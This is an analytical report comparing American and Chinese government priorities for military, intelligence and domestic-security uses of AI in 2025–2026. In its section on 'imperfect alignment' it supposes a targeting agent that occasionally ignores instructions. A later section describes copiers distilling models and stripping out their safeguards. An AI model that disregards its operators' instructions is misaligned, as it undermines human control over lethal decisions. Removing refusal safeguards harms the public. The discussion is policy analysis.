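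### New models in thirty days

The rest of Hegseth's strategy removes obstacles to these projects. Its most demanding part is a rule that new models must reach the forces within 30 days of public release. He made a company's ability to meet this rule a primary criterion in future purchases, arguing that the military can't work with models that are months or years old.

The military's approval process is far slower than that. Before software can run on a military network, an official must certify that it is secure enough by issuing an authorisation to operate. *The AI Acquisition Nexus* (Courtney 2026), a paper by a US Navy engineering officer, puts the usual wait at three to six months or longer in the Army, Navy and Air Force. A model could be out of date by the time it is approved. The Army has an extra problem, because approval for its office network doesn't cover devices in the field.

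Hegseth's answer is the Barrier Removal Board, which Michael's office runs. Hegseth's list of "blockers" includes the authorisations as well as contracting, hiring, data-sharing rules, and test and evaluation. He wants officials to weigh the trade-offs as if the country were at war. Courtney objects that the board will deal with problems one at a time, after they have caused a delay. He would rather have a standing certificate that every service accepts. At present, if the Navy wanted to adapt an Air Force system that predicts engine faults, its testers would have to evaluate the system from scratch and wouldn't have to read the Air Force's results. The Pentagon could end that duplication without making any test easier.

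Congress has also written some safeguards into statute, and the board can waive only requirements that are not in statute. The annual defence act that Trump signed on 18 December 2025, three weeks before the strategy, gave the Pentagon 180 days to write a policy on AI security and governance. It also required the Pentagon to set up a team by June 2026 to develop standards for the performance, testing and ethical use of AI models.

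Data is the other bottleneck. Hegseth ordered the department to obey the "DoD Data Decrees", rules that date from a memorandum issued under Biden in May 2021. Every part of the department had 30 days to send CDAO a catalogue of its data. CDAO can now order the release of any of it to people with a security clearance and a valid purpose, and an office that refuses must justify the refusal to Michael within seven days. Hegseth believes that two decades of combat and intelligence records give the United States an advantage no other military can copy. The records are rare, but American forces spent most of those years fighting insurgents, so a model trained on them may be of little use in a naval war with China.

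Courtney thinks the decrees solve the problem of finding data but not of using it. A Navy model trained on sonar recordings is no help to the Army without suitable Army data, and the services often label and store their data differently. Somebody has to convert the data before a model can learn from it, and a decree doesn't speed up that work.

### What is "imperfect alignment"?

In a paragraph headed "Speed Wins", Hegseth tells the department to accept that moving too slowly is riskier than "imperfect alignment". He doesn't define alignment, and the sentence could mean two quite different things.

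AI researchers use "alignment" to mean the match between what an AI system does and what its makers or users want. On this reading, Hegseth is willing to field systems that sometimes pursue the wrong goal. But officials also use the word to mean getting every office to agree before anyone acts. The surrounding paragraph covers learning speed, cycle times and adoption rates but not how models behave, which favours the second meaning. However, this is an AI strategy from a department that deals with AI companies every week, so the department's officials probably knew how readers would take the word.

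The ambiguity would matter if, for example, an officer found that a targeting agent occasionally ignored an instruction. Under one reading of the sentence, the secretary has told the officer to field the agent anyway, and under the other he has only told the officer to stop waiting for other offices to sign off. Hegseth's comparison of the two risks is an instruction about attitude, and the public text contains no estimate of either risk or other analysis to support it.

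### What Trump added in June 2026

Trump names no new weapon or battlefield tool in the public text of NSPM-11. The military tasks he sets mostly support work Hegseth had already begun. He orders the Secretary of War, the Director of National Intelligence and the heads of agencies with intelligence offices to buy new models faster and from several vendors. In the White House text, he blames earlier administrations for "dangerous dependencies on single vendors". This is slightly unfair to Biden, who also wanted simpler contracts so that the government could choose from a wide range of systems. Trump goes further than Biden by insisting that no company should be able to disable or secretly change an AI system that troops depend on.

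Trump wants the roadmap for computing power to include high-security AI computing facilities and a test range for national security uses, if Congress provides the money. The test range resembles the virtual proving ground that his advisers recommended the year before.

Trump also told the Secretary of Energy to develop AI for national security through the Genesis Mission, the administration's programme for using AI in science. In the public order, he set no deadline and named no particular application. Hegseth had already planned to use the computing platform the mission is building. The military applications could be broad, because the Energy Department's laboratories design American nuclear weapons as well as doing civilian research.

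On testing, Trump sounds more cautious than his defence secretary. Hegseth had listed test and evaluation among the blockers. Five months later, Trump told him to submit standard methods for testing national security AI, and told agencies to prioritise research on making AI reliable, steerable and controllable. NSPM-11 defines steerability as the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour so that it pursues a given set of objectives, which is close to what AI researchers mean by alignment. These orders show that Trump kept some of the older caution, although he did move speed to the front, as Small Wars Journal rightly said. They may also help explain why the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation welcomed the memorandum in Rocco's *White House National Security AI Memorandum Takes Meaningful Steps*.

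Much of the programme survived the change from Biden to Trump. Both presidents wanted agencies to buy commercial models, share them, hire more technical staff and build better computing facilities. Hegseth enforces data rules from the Biden era.

The role of allies shrank. Biden asked how the United States might build military AI with them. Hegseth writes of drawing on their access, capabilities and investments, and the only task concerning them in Trump's NSPM-11 is to share findings about threatening foreign AI. The attitude to safeguards also changed. Biden wrote of "responsible speed", and even the Action Plan of July 2025 recommended that the Pentagon keep refining its guidance on responsible AI. Six months later, Hegseth headed his section on the subject "Out with Utopian Idealism".

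The new emphasis on combat comes partly from comparing different kinds of text. A defence secretary's strategy naturally deals more with fighting than a president's memorandum to 26 officials. Biden's administration did have battlefield plans for AI, even though the memorandum emphasises them less. His Pentagon launched a drone programme, Replicator, in 2023, a year before NSM-25.

### Ranking the uses

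Hegseth gave the seven projects the same deadline and monthly reviews, so his strategy alone doesn't rank them. Differences between them appear in the other dated orders and in what officials have since published. The table leaves out Project Grant because nobody outside the Pentagon can tell what use it represents.

| Rank | Use | Dates beyond the July 2026 demonstration | Named officials or offices |
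|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | General-purpose models, mainly for office work (GenAI.mil, Enterprise Agents) | new models within 30 days of release; purchasing procedures revised by 3 October 2026 | CDAO, Secretary of War, intelligence chiefs |
| 2= | Decision support (Agent Network) | none published | CDAO and three regional commands |
| 2= | Drones (Swarm Forge) | quarterly events; packages ready within 90 days | CDAO |
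| 4 | Weapons development (Open Arsenal) | none published | CDAO and the Navy, for a hackathon |
| 5 | Simulation (Ender's Foundry) | none published | none for the project itself |

Decision support and drones are hard to rank against each other. Swarm Forge, the drone project, has a firmer timetable, but Agent Network, the decision-support project, has more definite users, since three commands have joined it. Weapons development and simulation are even closer, and their order depends on one hackathon.

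The ranking measures public commitment, which isn't the same as importance. CDAO had to publish its drone plans to get bids from companies, while a secret weapons project would rank near the bottom however well funded it was. Office software is also the easiest use to order and the safest to publicize. Still, the clearest military instruction in a campaign for dominance is to give staff the models the public already has. Rivals can buy or imitate those models, so any lasting advantage would have to come from using them better.

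### A defence strategy that barely mentions AI

Two weeks after his AI strategy, Hegseth issued the Department of War's *2026 National Defense Strategy* (2026), which sets priorities for all the armed forces. It mentions AI only once, in a sentence about defence factories. Hegseth wants to increase weapons production by adding capacity, helping innovators, adopting technologies "like artificial intelligence" and clearing away regulations. The document sets no aim for AI in combat.

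In DefenseScoop's *New U.S. defense strategy ‘barely mentions technology’* (2026), Stacie Pettyjohn of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, contrasted the new strategy with those of 2018 and 2022, which treated AI and other new technologies as the basis of American military dominance. By DefenseScoop's count, the 2022 strategy referred to technology in some form more than 70 times. Pettyjohn argued that Hegseth was betting on outproducing China instead of out-thinking it, and that China would win that contest because it has more factories, shipyards and industrial workers.

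Her criticism of the document is fair, but the AI strategy was only two weeks old, and Hegseth may have seen no need to repeat it. The forces' missions under the defence strategy are to protect the homeland and the Western Hemisphere and to deter China with a strong defence along the first island chain, the line of islands off China's coast. The bigger problem is that Hegseth doesn't explain in either document which AI tools would help with which mission. The choice of commands for Agent Network gives a hint about this, since the Pacific and Latin American commands cover two of the regions he cares about most.

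The two strategies also state conflicting aims. In the AI strategy Hegseth wants "Military AI Dominance", while in the defence strategy he writes that the goal is "not to dominate China" but to stop anyone from dominating the United States or its allies. A country could seek superior AI purely for defence, but Chinese planners who read both documents would have little reason to assume that this is the American aim.

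### The argument over speed

The best argument for hurrying is that delay also harms people. An article from the Council on Foreign Relations notes that when the United States had an uncontested technological edge, the main dangers in buying weapons were spending too much and moving faster than the forces could absorb. It argues that falling behind is now a far greater danger. Hegseth has made the same case, saying he intends to accept more risk in buying equipment so that troops face less risk in using it. But the article warns that the reforms will fail if they undermine the testing that shows whether new equipment works.

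In the Belfer Center's *Debating the U.S. National AI Strategy*, one side argued more boldly that a decisive strategic advantage might matter so much that an imperfect strategy today is better than a perfect one tomorrow. The other side answered that speed and innovation alone do not make a country secure. The first argument assumes that such an advantage is attainable. Trump promises a "decisive and enduring AI advantage" in NSPM-11, but his advisers wrote in the Action Plan that adversaries would probably soon have models like today's American ones. If no lead lasts, the United States would lose much less by spending a few months on testing.

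Many critics think Hegseth is wrong about what slows the Pentagon down. The legal commentary *Governance as a “Blocker”* objects that he treats oversight and speed as a zero-sum trade-off and turns safeguards that used to be the default into exceptions that officials must negotiate. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Is the Pentagon Slowing Artificial Intelligence Adoption?* defends human oversight and accountability rules as protection against catastrophic risks, and says procurement is what desperately needs reform. AI could help by drafting contracts in hours instead of weeks. Courtney's findings partly support the critics, since much of the delay he describes comes from services repeating each other's work.

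Hegseth ordered measures of "mission impact" as well as adoption, so an article in Inkstick goes slightly too far when it complains that the strategy measures success by the rate of adoption and not by reliability or performance. But counting users is easier than proving that software improved a military operation, and offices competing for money will be tempted to report the number of users.

Hegseth has also made "model objectivity" a primary criterion for buying new models and given CDAO 90 days to write benchmarks for it. He wants to exclude models with ideological tuning. Mark Dalton, in the R Street Institute's *Tech leader*, agrees that military AI needs to be accurate but asks what objectivity could mean when a model is judging an adversary's intentions or recommending which targets to attack first. Until CDAO has a good answer, the test could delay useful models without making them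 more truthful.

How fast it is wise to deploy a model also depends on its use. A reader can usually spot and fix a bad summary written by a model on GenAI.mil, but a mistaken target recommendation may kill people before anyone notices. Hegseth applies the 30-day rule to models at every level of the forces without distinguishing between these uses.

The Pentagon needs testers to move fast safely, and it has fewer than before. According to War on the Rocks, Hegseth cut the staff of the independent operational test office roughly in half in May 2025, with seven days to make the cuts. The office has since dropped nearly 100 programmes from its oversight list, and it hasn't adapted its methods to general-purpose models that change every few months. CDAO has its own testers, and in April Robert Malpass, one of its deputy chiefs, praised their work on AI safety and reliability. But War on the Rocks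 reports that resignations had thinned CDAO's testing staff too, and concludes that nobody in the Pentagon can evaluate generative AI independently on the scale required. Having fewer testers also makes the 30-day rule harder to meet, unless they check each model less thoroughly.

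## Which military uses does China put first?

China's armed forces have published nothing like Hegseth's strategy, which names projects and sets dates for demonstrations. Outsiders must infer their priorities from a few sentences in civilian plans, Party reports and white papers. Those sentences suggest that China's leaders most want to speed up the development of partly autonomous unmanned weapons. AI for commanders and wargames comes next, though the evidence for that is much weaker. Most of the more dramatic ideas about AI warfare that foreigners often attribute to Beijing come from individual officers.

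### Ten sentences in the 2017 plan

The State Council's 2017 plan has six groups of main tasks, and the fourth covers joint military and civilian work on AI. That passage is ten sentences long, a little over 1 per cent of the text in DigiChina's translation. Most of the sentences concern research, standards and contacts between institutions. In the only one that names military uses, the State Council calls for AI to give strong support to command and decision-making, wargaming, defence equipment "and other applications".

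The State Council named three military uses for AI: command and decision-making, wargaming, and equipment. It did not rank them, set a date for any of them or say how much a machine might decide alone. Command and decision-making could mean anything from sorting reports to recommending targets, and equipment could include almost any weapon. Wargaming lets officers rehearse a campaign against a simulated opponent, which is valuable to an army that last fought a major war in 1979.

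The plan also mentions defence briefly elsewhere. Defence comes last in a list of fields where AI should be in wide use by 2025, after manufacturing, medicine, cities and agriculture. Even with all such mentions included, defence takes up a very small part of the text.

The rest of the military passage deals with military-civil fusion, which is meant to move technology both ways. Tang, in *New Five-Year Plan Could Boost PLA Combat Power*, calls the two directions "spin-on" and "spin-off". (The PLA, or People's Liberation Army, is the collective name for China's armed forces.)

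Spin-on is the transfer of civilian technology to the military. Suppose a company makes software that spots faults on a production line and could also spot vehicles in drone footage. To sell it to the army, the company must find out what the army needs, get the right certificates and meet military technical standards. The State Council wanted to make this easier through compatible standards, shared research facilities and regular contact between companies, universities and the arms industry. It also invited civilian researchers to join major defence projects in AI.

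Spin-off moves military technology into civilian use, as when a defence institute adapts navigation software from a military drone for a crop sprayer. The State Council's plan has one sentence on spin-off and more on bringing civilian AI into defence. It also lists military-civil fusion among its basic principles, under the heading "Open-Source and Open", next to sharing between universities and industry.

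### From "on the horizon" to "fast-track"

China's 2015 defence white paper already described weapons as becoming "long-range precision, intelligent, stealthy and unmanned", according to the Jamestown Foundation's *The Chinese Military Reforms and Transforms in the “New Era”*. The next white paper, the State Council Information Office's *China’s National Defense in the New Era* (2019), contains the most quoted official line on the subject, that "intelligent warfare is on the horizon". NIDS, the Japanese defence ministry's research institute, read this as a hint that Beijing was aware of a new form of war.

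The same white paper said that the PLA had not finished mechanization (tanks, ships and aircraft) and urgently needed to improve at informatization (networks that connect sensors, commanders and guided weapons). Intelligentization (*zhinenghua*) adds AI to both. The paper mentioned speeding up an "intelligent military" but set dated goals only for mechanization, due by 2020, and for modernization in general.

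China's 2019 defence white paper discussed AI mainly as something other countries might use against China. It warned of "technology surprise" and a widening gap between generations of technology, and accused the United States of pursuing "absolute military superiority". White papers are written partly for foreign readers, as this one's preface states. Its admission that the PLA "still lags far behind" would reassure those readers and help justify a bigger defence budget at home.

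In his report to the Communist Party's congress in October 2022, Xi Jinping told the armed forces to "speed up the development of unmanned, intelligent combat capabilities" and to study the characteristics of "informatized and intelligent warfare" and the laws that govern it (official English text, NPC Observer's *20th Party Congress Report*, 2023). The Strategist's *Xi’s CCP congress speech indicates a major push towards military intelligentisation* rightly calls this much more specific than the 2019 paper. The report also carries more authority, because the PLA answers to the Party and a congress report sets the Party's line for the next five years.

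The order to study matters as well as the order to build, because intelligentization includes new strategies for using AI and not only the equipment. The Hudson Institute made this point in a commentary on Xi's report, arguing that an army can fight in a new way even if only a small share of its units have the newest weapons.

China's latest policy is in the five-year plan that the national legislature approved in March 2026. The *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*, as translated by EUCLERA, a project on Chinese legal reform, includes the order to "fast-track the development of unmanned, intelligent combat forces and counter-capabilities". The change from "capabilities" to "forces" probably comes from the translation, since the Chinese phrase that The Strategist quotes from 2022 can mean either. The mention of counter-capabilities is new and presumably refers to ways to jam,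 deceive or shoot down an enemy's drones.

The planners also want forces in new domains to grow and become ready for combat, which suggests a move from trial units to large ones. They want the PLA to make more use of its data to build an "intelligent military system". Tang found that both the data work and the unmanned, intelligent forces appear for the first time in a five-year plan of the Xi era.

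Judging by the order in which it lists combat forces, China's 15th Five-Year Plan treats AI as an urgent military task but not the first one. Strategic deterrence, which mainly means nuclear weapons, comes first, followed by forces for new domains and then unmanned, intelligent forces. *Decoding China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (Marcrum, 2026) argues, in a different context, that order carries some weight in Chinese official documents. The defence part of the plan fills about three pages of a translation more than 170 pages long, and much of it concerns budgets, discipline, purchasing and mobilisation. The defence publisher Janes slightly overstated the plan's emphasis when it reported that the plan prioritises the PLA's move towards intelligentized warfare.

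Marcrum also shows that the Party became more pessimistic about the world while it was preparing the plan. The draft recommendations of October 2025 already mentioned turmoil and great-power rivalry. By March 2026 the drafters had added that uncertainty and instability abroad had increased markedly. Marcrum thinks that new American strategies and the American operations in Venezuela and Iran probably contributed to this change. These events can't explain the order to speed up work on unmanned weapons, though, because Xi had given it more than three years earlier.

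The Information Office published two other white papers between these texts. The first, in May 2025, covered national security in general, and CSIS's *What China's 2025 White Paper Says About Its Maritime Strategy* describes it as the first official policy document of its kind since the 2019 defence paper. The second, in November, was the State Council Information Office's *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (2025). It warns that military uses of AI are developing quickly and that the militarization of emerging fields is accelerating, and it promises that China will never join an arms race "in any form". Four months later, the legislature approved a plan to fast-track intelligent combat forces. Chinese officials would call those forces defensive, but an American planner would see the plan as part of the acceleration that the white paper deplores.

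### What officers mean by intelligentized warfare

Officers at the PLA's academies and research institutes have written newspaper articles, books and textbooks that try to explain how to fight an intelligentized war, which these official texts don't do. Most of the officers start with speed. Satellites, drones and radars produce more data than a headquarters can read. AI could sort it, predict what the enemy will do and suggest responses, so that the commander acts while the enemy is still reacting to a situation that has already changed. The idea draws heavily on John Boyd, an American air force colonel who described combat as a race to observe, orient, decide and act.

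Chen Hanghui, of the PLA's Army Command College, went further and suggested that combat might reach a "singularity", at which human thinking can no longer keep up and machines have to make more of the decisions. *Battlefield Singularity* (Kania, 2017), a study of AI and China's future military power, made the term well known in English.

The argument then moves to drone swarms. A human crew can control only a few aircraft, but fast enough software could coordinate hundreds. The drones would share sensor data, attack from several directions and keep attacking after losing some of the swarm. If each drone costs less than the missile needed to stop it, the defender runs out of missiles or money first.

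An army that depends on AI in this way has a new weakness, because an enemy can manipulate the AI's inputs. Decoys, false signals and corrupted data could cause a model to produce a false picture of the battlefield even when its sensors are intact. Some Chinese writers therefore speak of *zhizhiquan*, or command of intelligence, by analogy with command of the air.

Other writers also treat people's minds as a target. In a 2014 book, Zeng Huafeng and Shi Haiming of the National University of Defense Technology wrote about *zhinaoquan*, roughly "command of the brain". Later writers added AI, which could tailor propaganda to individual soldiers or fake a message from their commander. The aim is to break the enemy's will, ideally before the main battle begins. Chinese strategists often trace this aim to Sunzi.

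The argument has some large gaps. Analysing false data faster only produces mistakes sooner, and China's own systems would be open to the same deception. It is also hard to see how Xi would keep political control in a battle too fast for people to follow. His 2022 report and the 2026 plan both require the Party's absolute leadership of the armed forces and give ultimate responsibility to the chairman of the Central Military Commission, a post Xi holds.

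The Party wants officers to produce new military theory, but that doesn't make any particular theory they produce official. Tang reports that regulations on military theory took effect on 1 March 2026, with annual plans and a way of measuring whether a theory improves combat effectiveness. He expects changes in doctrine to follow, especially in how the services fight together.

Writers outside the armed forces make it even harder to distinguish Xi's statements from their own. Sun Bolin (2026), an adviser to the Chinese Association of Automation, cites Xi's remarks on AI and manufacturing in *强军利器的人工智能技术*, an article on AI as a tool for a stronger military. Sun then adds that the same instruction applies to the military. This addition is his own, but readers of a hurried translation might attribute it to Xi.

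| Claim | Who makes it | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AI should support command, wargaming and equipment | State Council, 2017 | instruction to civilian bodies |
| Intelligent warfare is "on the horizon" | State Council Information Office, 2019 | official assessment |
| The PLA must speed up unmanned, intelligent forces | Xi, 2022; five-year plan, 2026 | Party and state policy |
| The PLA must build counter-capabilities | five-year plan, 2026 | state policy |
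| Combat will become too fast for human thought | Chen Hanghui | officer's theory |
| Swarms will overwhelm expensive defences | various officers | theory, though it fits the policy on unmanned forces |
| Command of the brain can decide a war | Zeng Huafeng and Shi Haiming | military academics' theory |

### A military programme in civilian dress?

Some foreign analysts think China's civilian AI plans are largely a cover for military ones. In *從軍民融合探討中共人工智慧運用於國防戰力之研究*, published in a Taiwanese military police journal, Wang Pengcheng (2020) argued that military-civil fusion would inevitably lead the PLA to make full military use of private companies' AI.

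Triolo and Goodrich (2018), in *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead*, found that three PLA organisations had seats in the office that carries out the 2017 plan. They judged that the PLA mainly wanted to adopt private-sector AI quickly. The State Council's research priorities also suit military use. They include controlling unmanned vehicles and making decisions with incomplete information, as commanders routinely must.

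However, a delivery company could use the same research, and much else in Triolo and Goodrich's account makes the plan look like ordinary industrial policy. The Ministry of Science and Technology leads the office that implements it, and Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent were investing in AI well before the plan existed. The ministry also set up a 27-person advisory committee. Judging by the posts and specialities listed, three members had clear military or defence-industry ties and five came from companies. The others included experts in immunology, city planning and farming.

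The poor record of fusion is another reason to doubt that China's AI companies are already an arm of the PLA. Xi set up a commission in 2017 to promote fusion. According to Tang, the PLA's newspaper was warning by 2019 that the work was slow or even stalling in some regions, and in 2025 officials were still adjusting the certificates that companies need. The 2026 plan calls for better "green channels" for civilian technology, a term that EUCLERA's translators render simply as "channel". Green channels let users bypass normal procedures, so the call to improve them suggests that those procedures are still an obstacle.

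Tang also suspects that much of the new language on fusion came from local governments and companies rather than senior officers. If so, some of the pressure to militarise civilian technology comes from businesses that want defence contracts.

Failure is weak evidence of China's intentions, and so is the small share of text given to defence. A plan for civilian bodies would have a short defence chapter even if the military programme were enormous. The government printed the military aim and sent it to every province, so the aim was not hidden. The civilian documents are best read as industrial plans that openly name the PLA as a customer. Any secret military programme is more likely to be in the PLA's own plans.

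The most recent text, the 2026 plan, may make the PLA more than a "customer". It says that all major infrastructure must meet defence requirements, and that the armed forces should submit those requirements in advance. If this covers data centres, the PLA could influence how companies build them in peacetime. That would go further than the emergency access to computing power that Trump's advisers recommended.

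The vocabulary has changed too. The defence sections of Xi's 2022 report and the 2026 plan don't use the phrase "military-civil fusion", which American officials had turned into an accusation. They refer instead to "integrated national strategies and strategic capabilities", but they still call for the military and civilian sectors to share resources and align their plans, so the new wording doesn't show that Beijing has given up the policy.

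### Where the American and Chinese lists overlap

The US and Chinese governments both want AI to help commanders make decisions, improve wargames and run unmanned weapons. Both expect much of the technology to come from private companies, and both complain that their own procedures keep it out. To address this, Hegseth turned to a board that can waive rules, while Beijing used the green channel.

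Chinese and American priorities overlap most in unmanned weapons, where both countries have ordered faster work. But the Pentagon has set numbers and deadlines for its drone swarms, while the Chinese plan contains no numbers, types or dates before 2030. The overlap is weaker in decision support, which is a named project with specific users in the United States and one item in a 2017 list in China.

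Some uses appear in only one country's documents. The Chinese defence passages mention no equivalent of GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's website for office AI. The PLA may well have such tools, but its leaders haven't presented them as a route to military strength. China's five-year plan lists counter-capabilities separately, whereas no Pentagon project with a clear public purpose is mainly about stopping enemy drones.

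Other similarities are only in the wording. China's planners want to "maintain the initiative and shape our posture through targeted operations", which sounds like Hegseth's "dynamic pressure", but the Chinese sentence is about using combat forces in general and doesn't mention AI.

In DigiChina's translation of the 2017 plan, "swarm intelligence" is one of the main research fields, and it mostly concerns people pooling their knowledge online, as they do on Wikipedia. The State Council describes it as mass collaboration over the internet, on a scale of tens of millions, and the translators elsewhere call it "collective", "group" or "crowd" intelligence. The term is easy to confuse with drone swarms, which are the subject of the Pentagon's Swarm Forge.

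## What would each government do with AI in intelligence and domestic security?

American presidents want AI to help intelligence agencies process the material they collect, to keep track of other countries' AI, and to stop foreigners from copying American models. Only the first is a use for a lead in AI, since the other two measure the lead and protect it. China's State Council publishes almost nothing about foreign intelligence, but it says it expects AI to help it police the country and keep society stable.

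### Reading what the agencies collect

Intelligence agencies collect far more than their staff can read, watch or listen to. An AI model can translate intercepted calls, summarise thousands of documents or pick out satellite photographs that show a change, leaving people to judge what the material means. Trump's White House Action Plan says AI is already particularly good at processing raw intelligence and predicts it will become much more capable.

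Biden's main concern was where such models would run. Agencies can't send secret material to a company's ordinary servers, so they need their own secure computers, and running frontier models takes many chips. In NSM-25, Biden told the Pentagon, the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies to consider large-scale AI whenever they planned, built or renovated computing facilities. Where appropriate, they were to build facilities able to run frontier AI for intelligence analysis and scientific research. He set no deadline and left the agencies to decide what was appropriate.

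Trump's advisers later recommended technical standards for high-security AI data centres and wider use of classified computing. In NSPM-11, Trump also ordered intelligence and defence chiefs to start exchanges of data and models by 3 October 2026. Staff would be able to reach the shared data and models from several "enclaves", or networks that agencies keep separate for security. If one agency had trained a model to recognise missile launchers, for example, another could use it without training its own from scratch.

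Agencies separate their networks to limit how much one traitor or intruder can see. A model trained on several agencies' secrets could undo that by revealing secrets to users who aren't cleared to know them. Biden required the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies to cover this problem when they revised their rules. They also had to cover biased or inaccurate outputs and threats to "analytic integrity", such as a fluent but wrong summary that ends up in a president's briefing. Trump rescinded these requirements with the rest of NSM-25, and his public text doesn't explain how the exchanges will keep secrets apart.

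Biden also noted that AI had extracted previously inaccessible information from redacted and anonymised data, and he wanted agencies to consider this when deciding what to declassify. He was concerned with protecting American secrets, but an American analyst could use the same technique on another government's published files or on supposedly anonymous records about Americans.

### Watching other countries' AI

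The Action Plan recommends several kinds of intelligence work on foreign AI. To support export controls, intelligence officials would work with the Commerce Department to find out where smuggled chips are going. The plan also recommends that the agencies collect intelligence on foreign frontier projects and pass it to the Energy Department, Commerce's AI testing centre and the White House. The testing centre would examine rivals' models for foreign influence and for backdoors, which are hidden ways for an outsider to control a system.

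The plan's comparison of how far security agencies have adopted AI has a more practical purpose, since the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies are supposed to adjust their own programmes based on what they find. The advisers call the results "net assessments", a Pentagon term for studies that weigh both sides' strengths and weaknesses. They ask officials to "update" them, which implies that earlier ones exist.

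Trump made part of this an order in section 4(e) of the White House text of NSPM-11. The Director of National Intelligence must give priority to foreign AI at every level from chips to applications, and to how foreigners use and regulate it. The threats he wants covered include those to America's economic security and "strategic competitiveness" as well as to its national security.

Trump's order uses the word "foreign" rather than "adversary", so it could cover a European AI law that officials thought would hurt American companies. He may not have intended this, and the same paragraph directs the Secretary of State to plan how to share findings with allies. But nothing in the order excludes allied governments or companies as subjects.

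Biden's public order on intelligence collection was narrower and more defensive than Trump's. He gave his staff and the intelligence director's office 90 days to review the country's intelligence priorities, so that agencies would get better at detecting foreign spies targeting American AI. Trump also wants intelligence on the AI that foreigners are building.

Some of this is easy to find out, since anybody can test a released model. Unreleased models and new training methods are much harder to learn about. Adoption may be the hardest, because an agency can count another army's software licences without learning whether its officers trust the software.

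These assessments matter more than their few lines in the documents suggest. The American texts set no public test for dominance, so secret comparisons may be the closest thing the government has to a measure of it. The assessments would also matter in the standoff that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang describe. Good intelligence could prevent a panicked attack on a harmless project, but it would also help an attacker identify which data centre to hit.

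### Keeping American models from being copied

In section 3.2 of NSM-25, Biden judged that foreign states were almost certainly trying to obtain American AI for their own security purposes. He listed their usual methods as joint research, investments, insiders and cyber espionage. He gave the Office of the Director of National Intelligence and other agencies 180 days to identify the critical points in the AI supply chain and the most likely ways foreigners could disrupt or compromise them.

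Biden was especially worried about "critical technical artifacts", which would make a powerful model much cheaper to recreate or use. One example is a model's weights, the numbers set during training. Anyone who steals them has the model without paying to train it. Biden told the foreign investment review committee to consider whether a deal would give foreigners access to these artifacts or to secret training techniques. He also warned of laws that make companies transfer technology or store data locally.

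A rival can copy much of a model's ability without any of this, through distillation. The rival sends the model many questions, records the answers, and trains another model to answer the same way. The weights never leave the developer's computers. Developers routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones, so the American complaint is about copying without permission. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) describes attackers who query models such as Claude or Gemini millions of times to build training data.

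The best public figures on the copying of AI models come from Anthropic, which makes Claude. According to The Next Web's *White House accuses China of industrial-scale AI model distillation*, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot AI, of using 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. That averages about 670 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer might reach, so an AI company checking one account at a time could miss the copying. OpenAI had made a similar accusation against DeepSeek in February 2026.

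The White House made the same accusation on 23 April 2026 in a memorandum, NSTM-4. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser and one of the Action Plan's three signatories, accused entities "principally based in China" of deliberate, industrial-scale distillation and promised to work with American companies to identify it, the Associated Press (2026) reported. The day before, the House Foreign Affairs Committee had advanced a bill that would require assessments of distillation attacks and a public list of those responsible, and would authorise sanctions against them, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*.

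According to ASIS International, an association of security professionals, Kratsios was mainly concerned that copiers can sell products that seem to match American models on selected benchmarks at a fraction of the cost, and that they can strip out the original models' safeguards. The first concern is largely commercial, and the phrase "selected benchmarks" suggests that the copies are worse than they look. The second is more serious for security, since a developer may have spent months teaching a model to refuse to help with weapons. Kratsios added that copiers could remove whatever keeps a model ideologically neutral, a concern that has more to do with Trump's domestic politics than with China.

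A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai calls the accusation the start of a new round of technology controls and attributes it to American unease about China's progress, especially with open-source models. American officials do have a motive to play up distillation, and so do the companies, which would like fewer cheap competitors. But Anthropic's account gives specific names and numbers, and copying could be widespread even if it is also a convenient argument for controls that Washington already wanted.

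Six weeks later, Trump assigned the problem to the security agencies. NSPM-11 lists "malicious distillation attacks" among the threats to American AI, whereas Biden's section on protecting models doesn't mention distillation. The work runs through the AI Security Center at the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects government networks. The centre's partnerships with willing companies may include sharing intelligence on threats, staging mock attacks, strengthening data centres and helping to vet staff. Trump compared some of this help to what the government already gives arms manufacturers.

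Better security would probably do more to prevent the theft of weights than to prevent distillation. A company can lock up its weights, but it makes money by selling its model's answers, which others could use to train their own models. It can block suspicious accounts and limit how much each customer asks, though these measures also inconvenience honest customers. The Action Plan also calls for the whole world to use American AI, which would give companies many more accounts to monitor.

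### Policing, courts and the public mood in China

China's *New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* (State Council, 2017) says that AI can give early warning of major developments affecting infrastructure and "social security", which here means public safety. It says AI can also "grasp group cognition and psychological changes in a timely manner" and help the authorities act first, and it calls AI's role in maintaining social stability "irreplaceable". These claims appear in the plan's opening part, in a paragraph mostly about better schools, medicine, pensions and public services.

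The plan doesn't explain how AI would do this. One plausible system would collect social media posts, complaints and calls to government hotlines, use models to sort them by subject and mood, and alert officials when anger about something rose quickly in one place. If the alert was about unpaid wages at a factory, officials could choose to make the owner pay, delete the workers' posts or arrest the organisers, and the plan's wording would allow any of these.

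The plan's later list of tasks is more specific. For public security, the State Council wants video analysis, biometric identification (recognising people by their faces, voices or other physical traits) and smart products for the police. It also wants monitoring platforms for neighbourhood management, criminal investigation and counter-terrorism, and trial areas where local authorities would use AI. The same passage ends with food safety and natural disasters. The Chinese word *anquan* covers both safety and security, so Chinese planners often put natural disasters and terrorism under one heading.

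China already claimed in 2017 to lead the world in recognising speech and images, the skills most useful for this kind of monitoring. Accuracy matters because the systems scan so many people. A camera system that wrongly flagged one face in 10,000 would raise 100 false alarms for every million people who walked past. But a government can watch its own streets without being ahead of other countries, as long as its systems are good enough and it can trust its suppliers. The State Council put social stability in its paragraph on society, separate from the one on international competition, which also suggests that it saw stability as a benefit of AI in general rather than of being ahead of other countries.

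The plan calls for AI to help courts collect evidence, analyse cases and read legal documents, but it doesn't propose that AI decide verdicts. Its proposed shared data platform would also cover court personnel and "dynamic monitoring", so managers might use it to supervise judges as well as help them.

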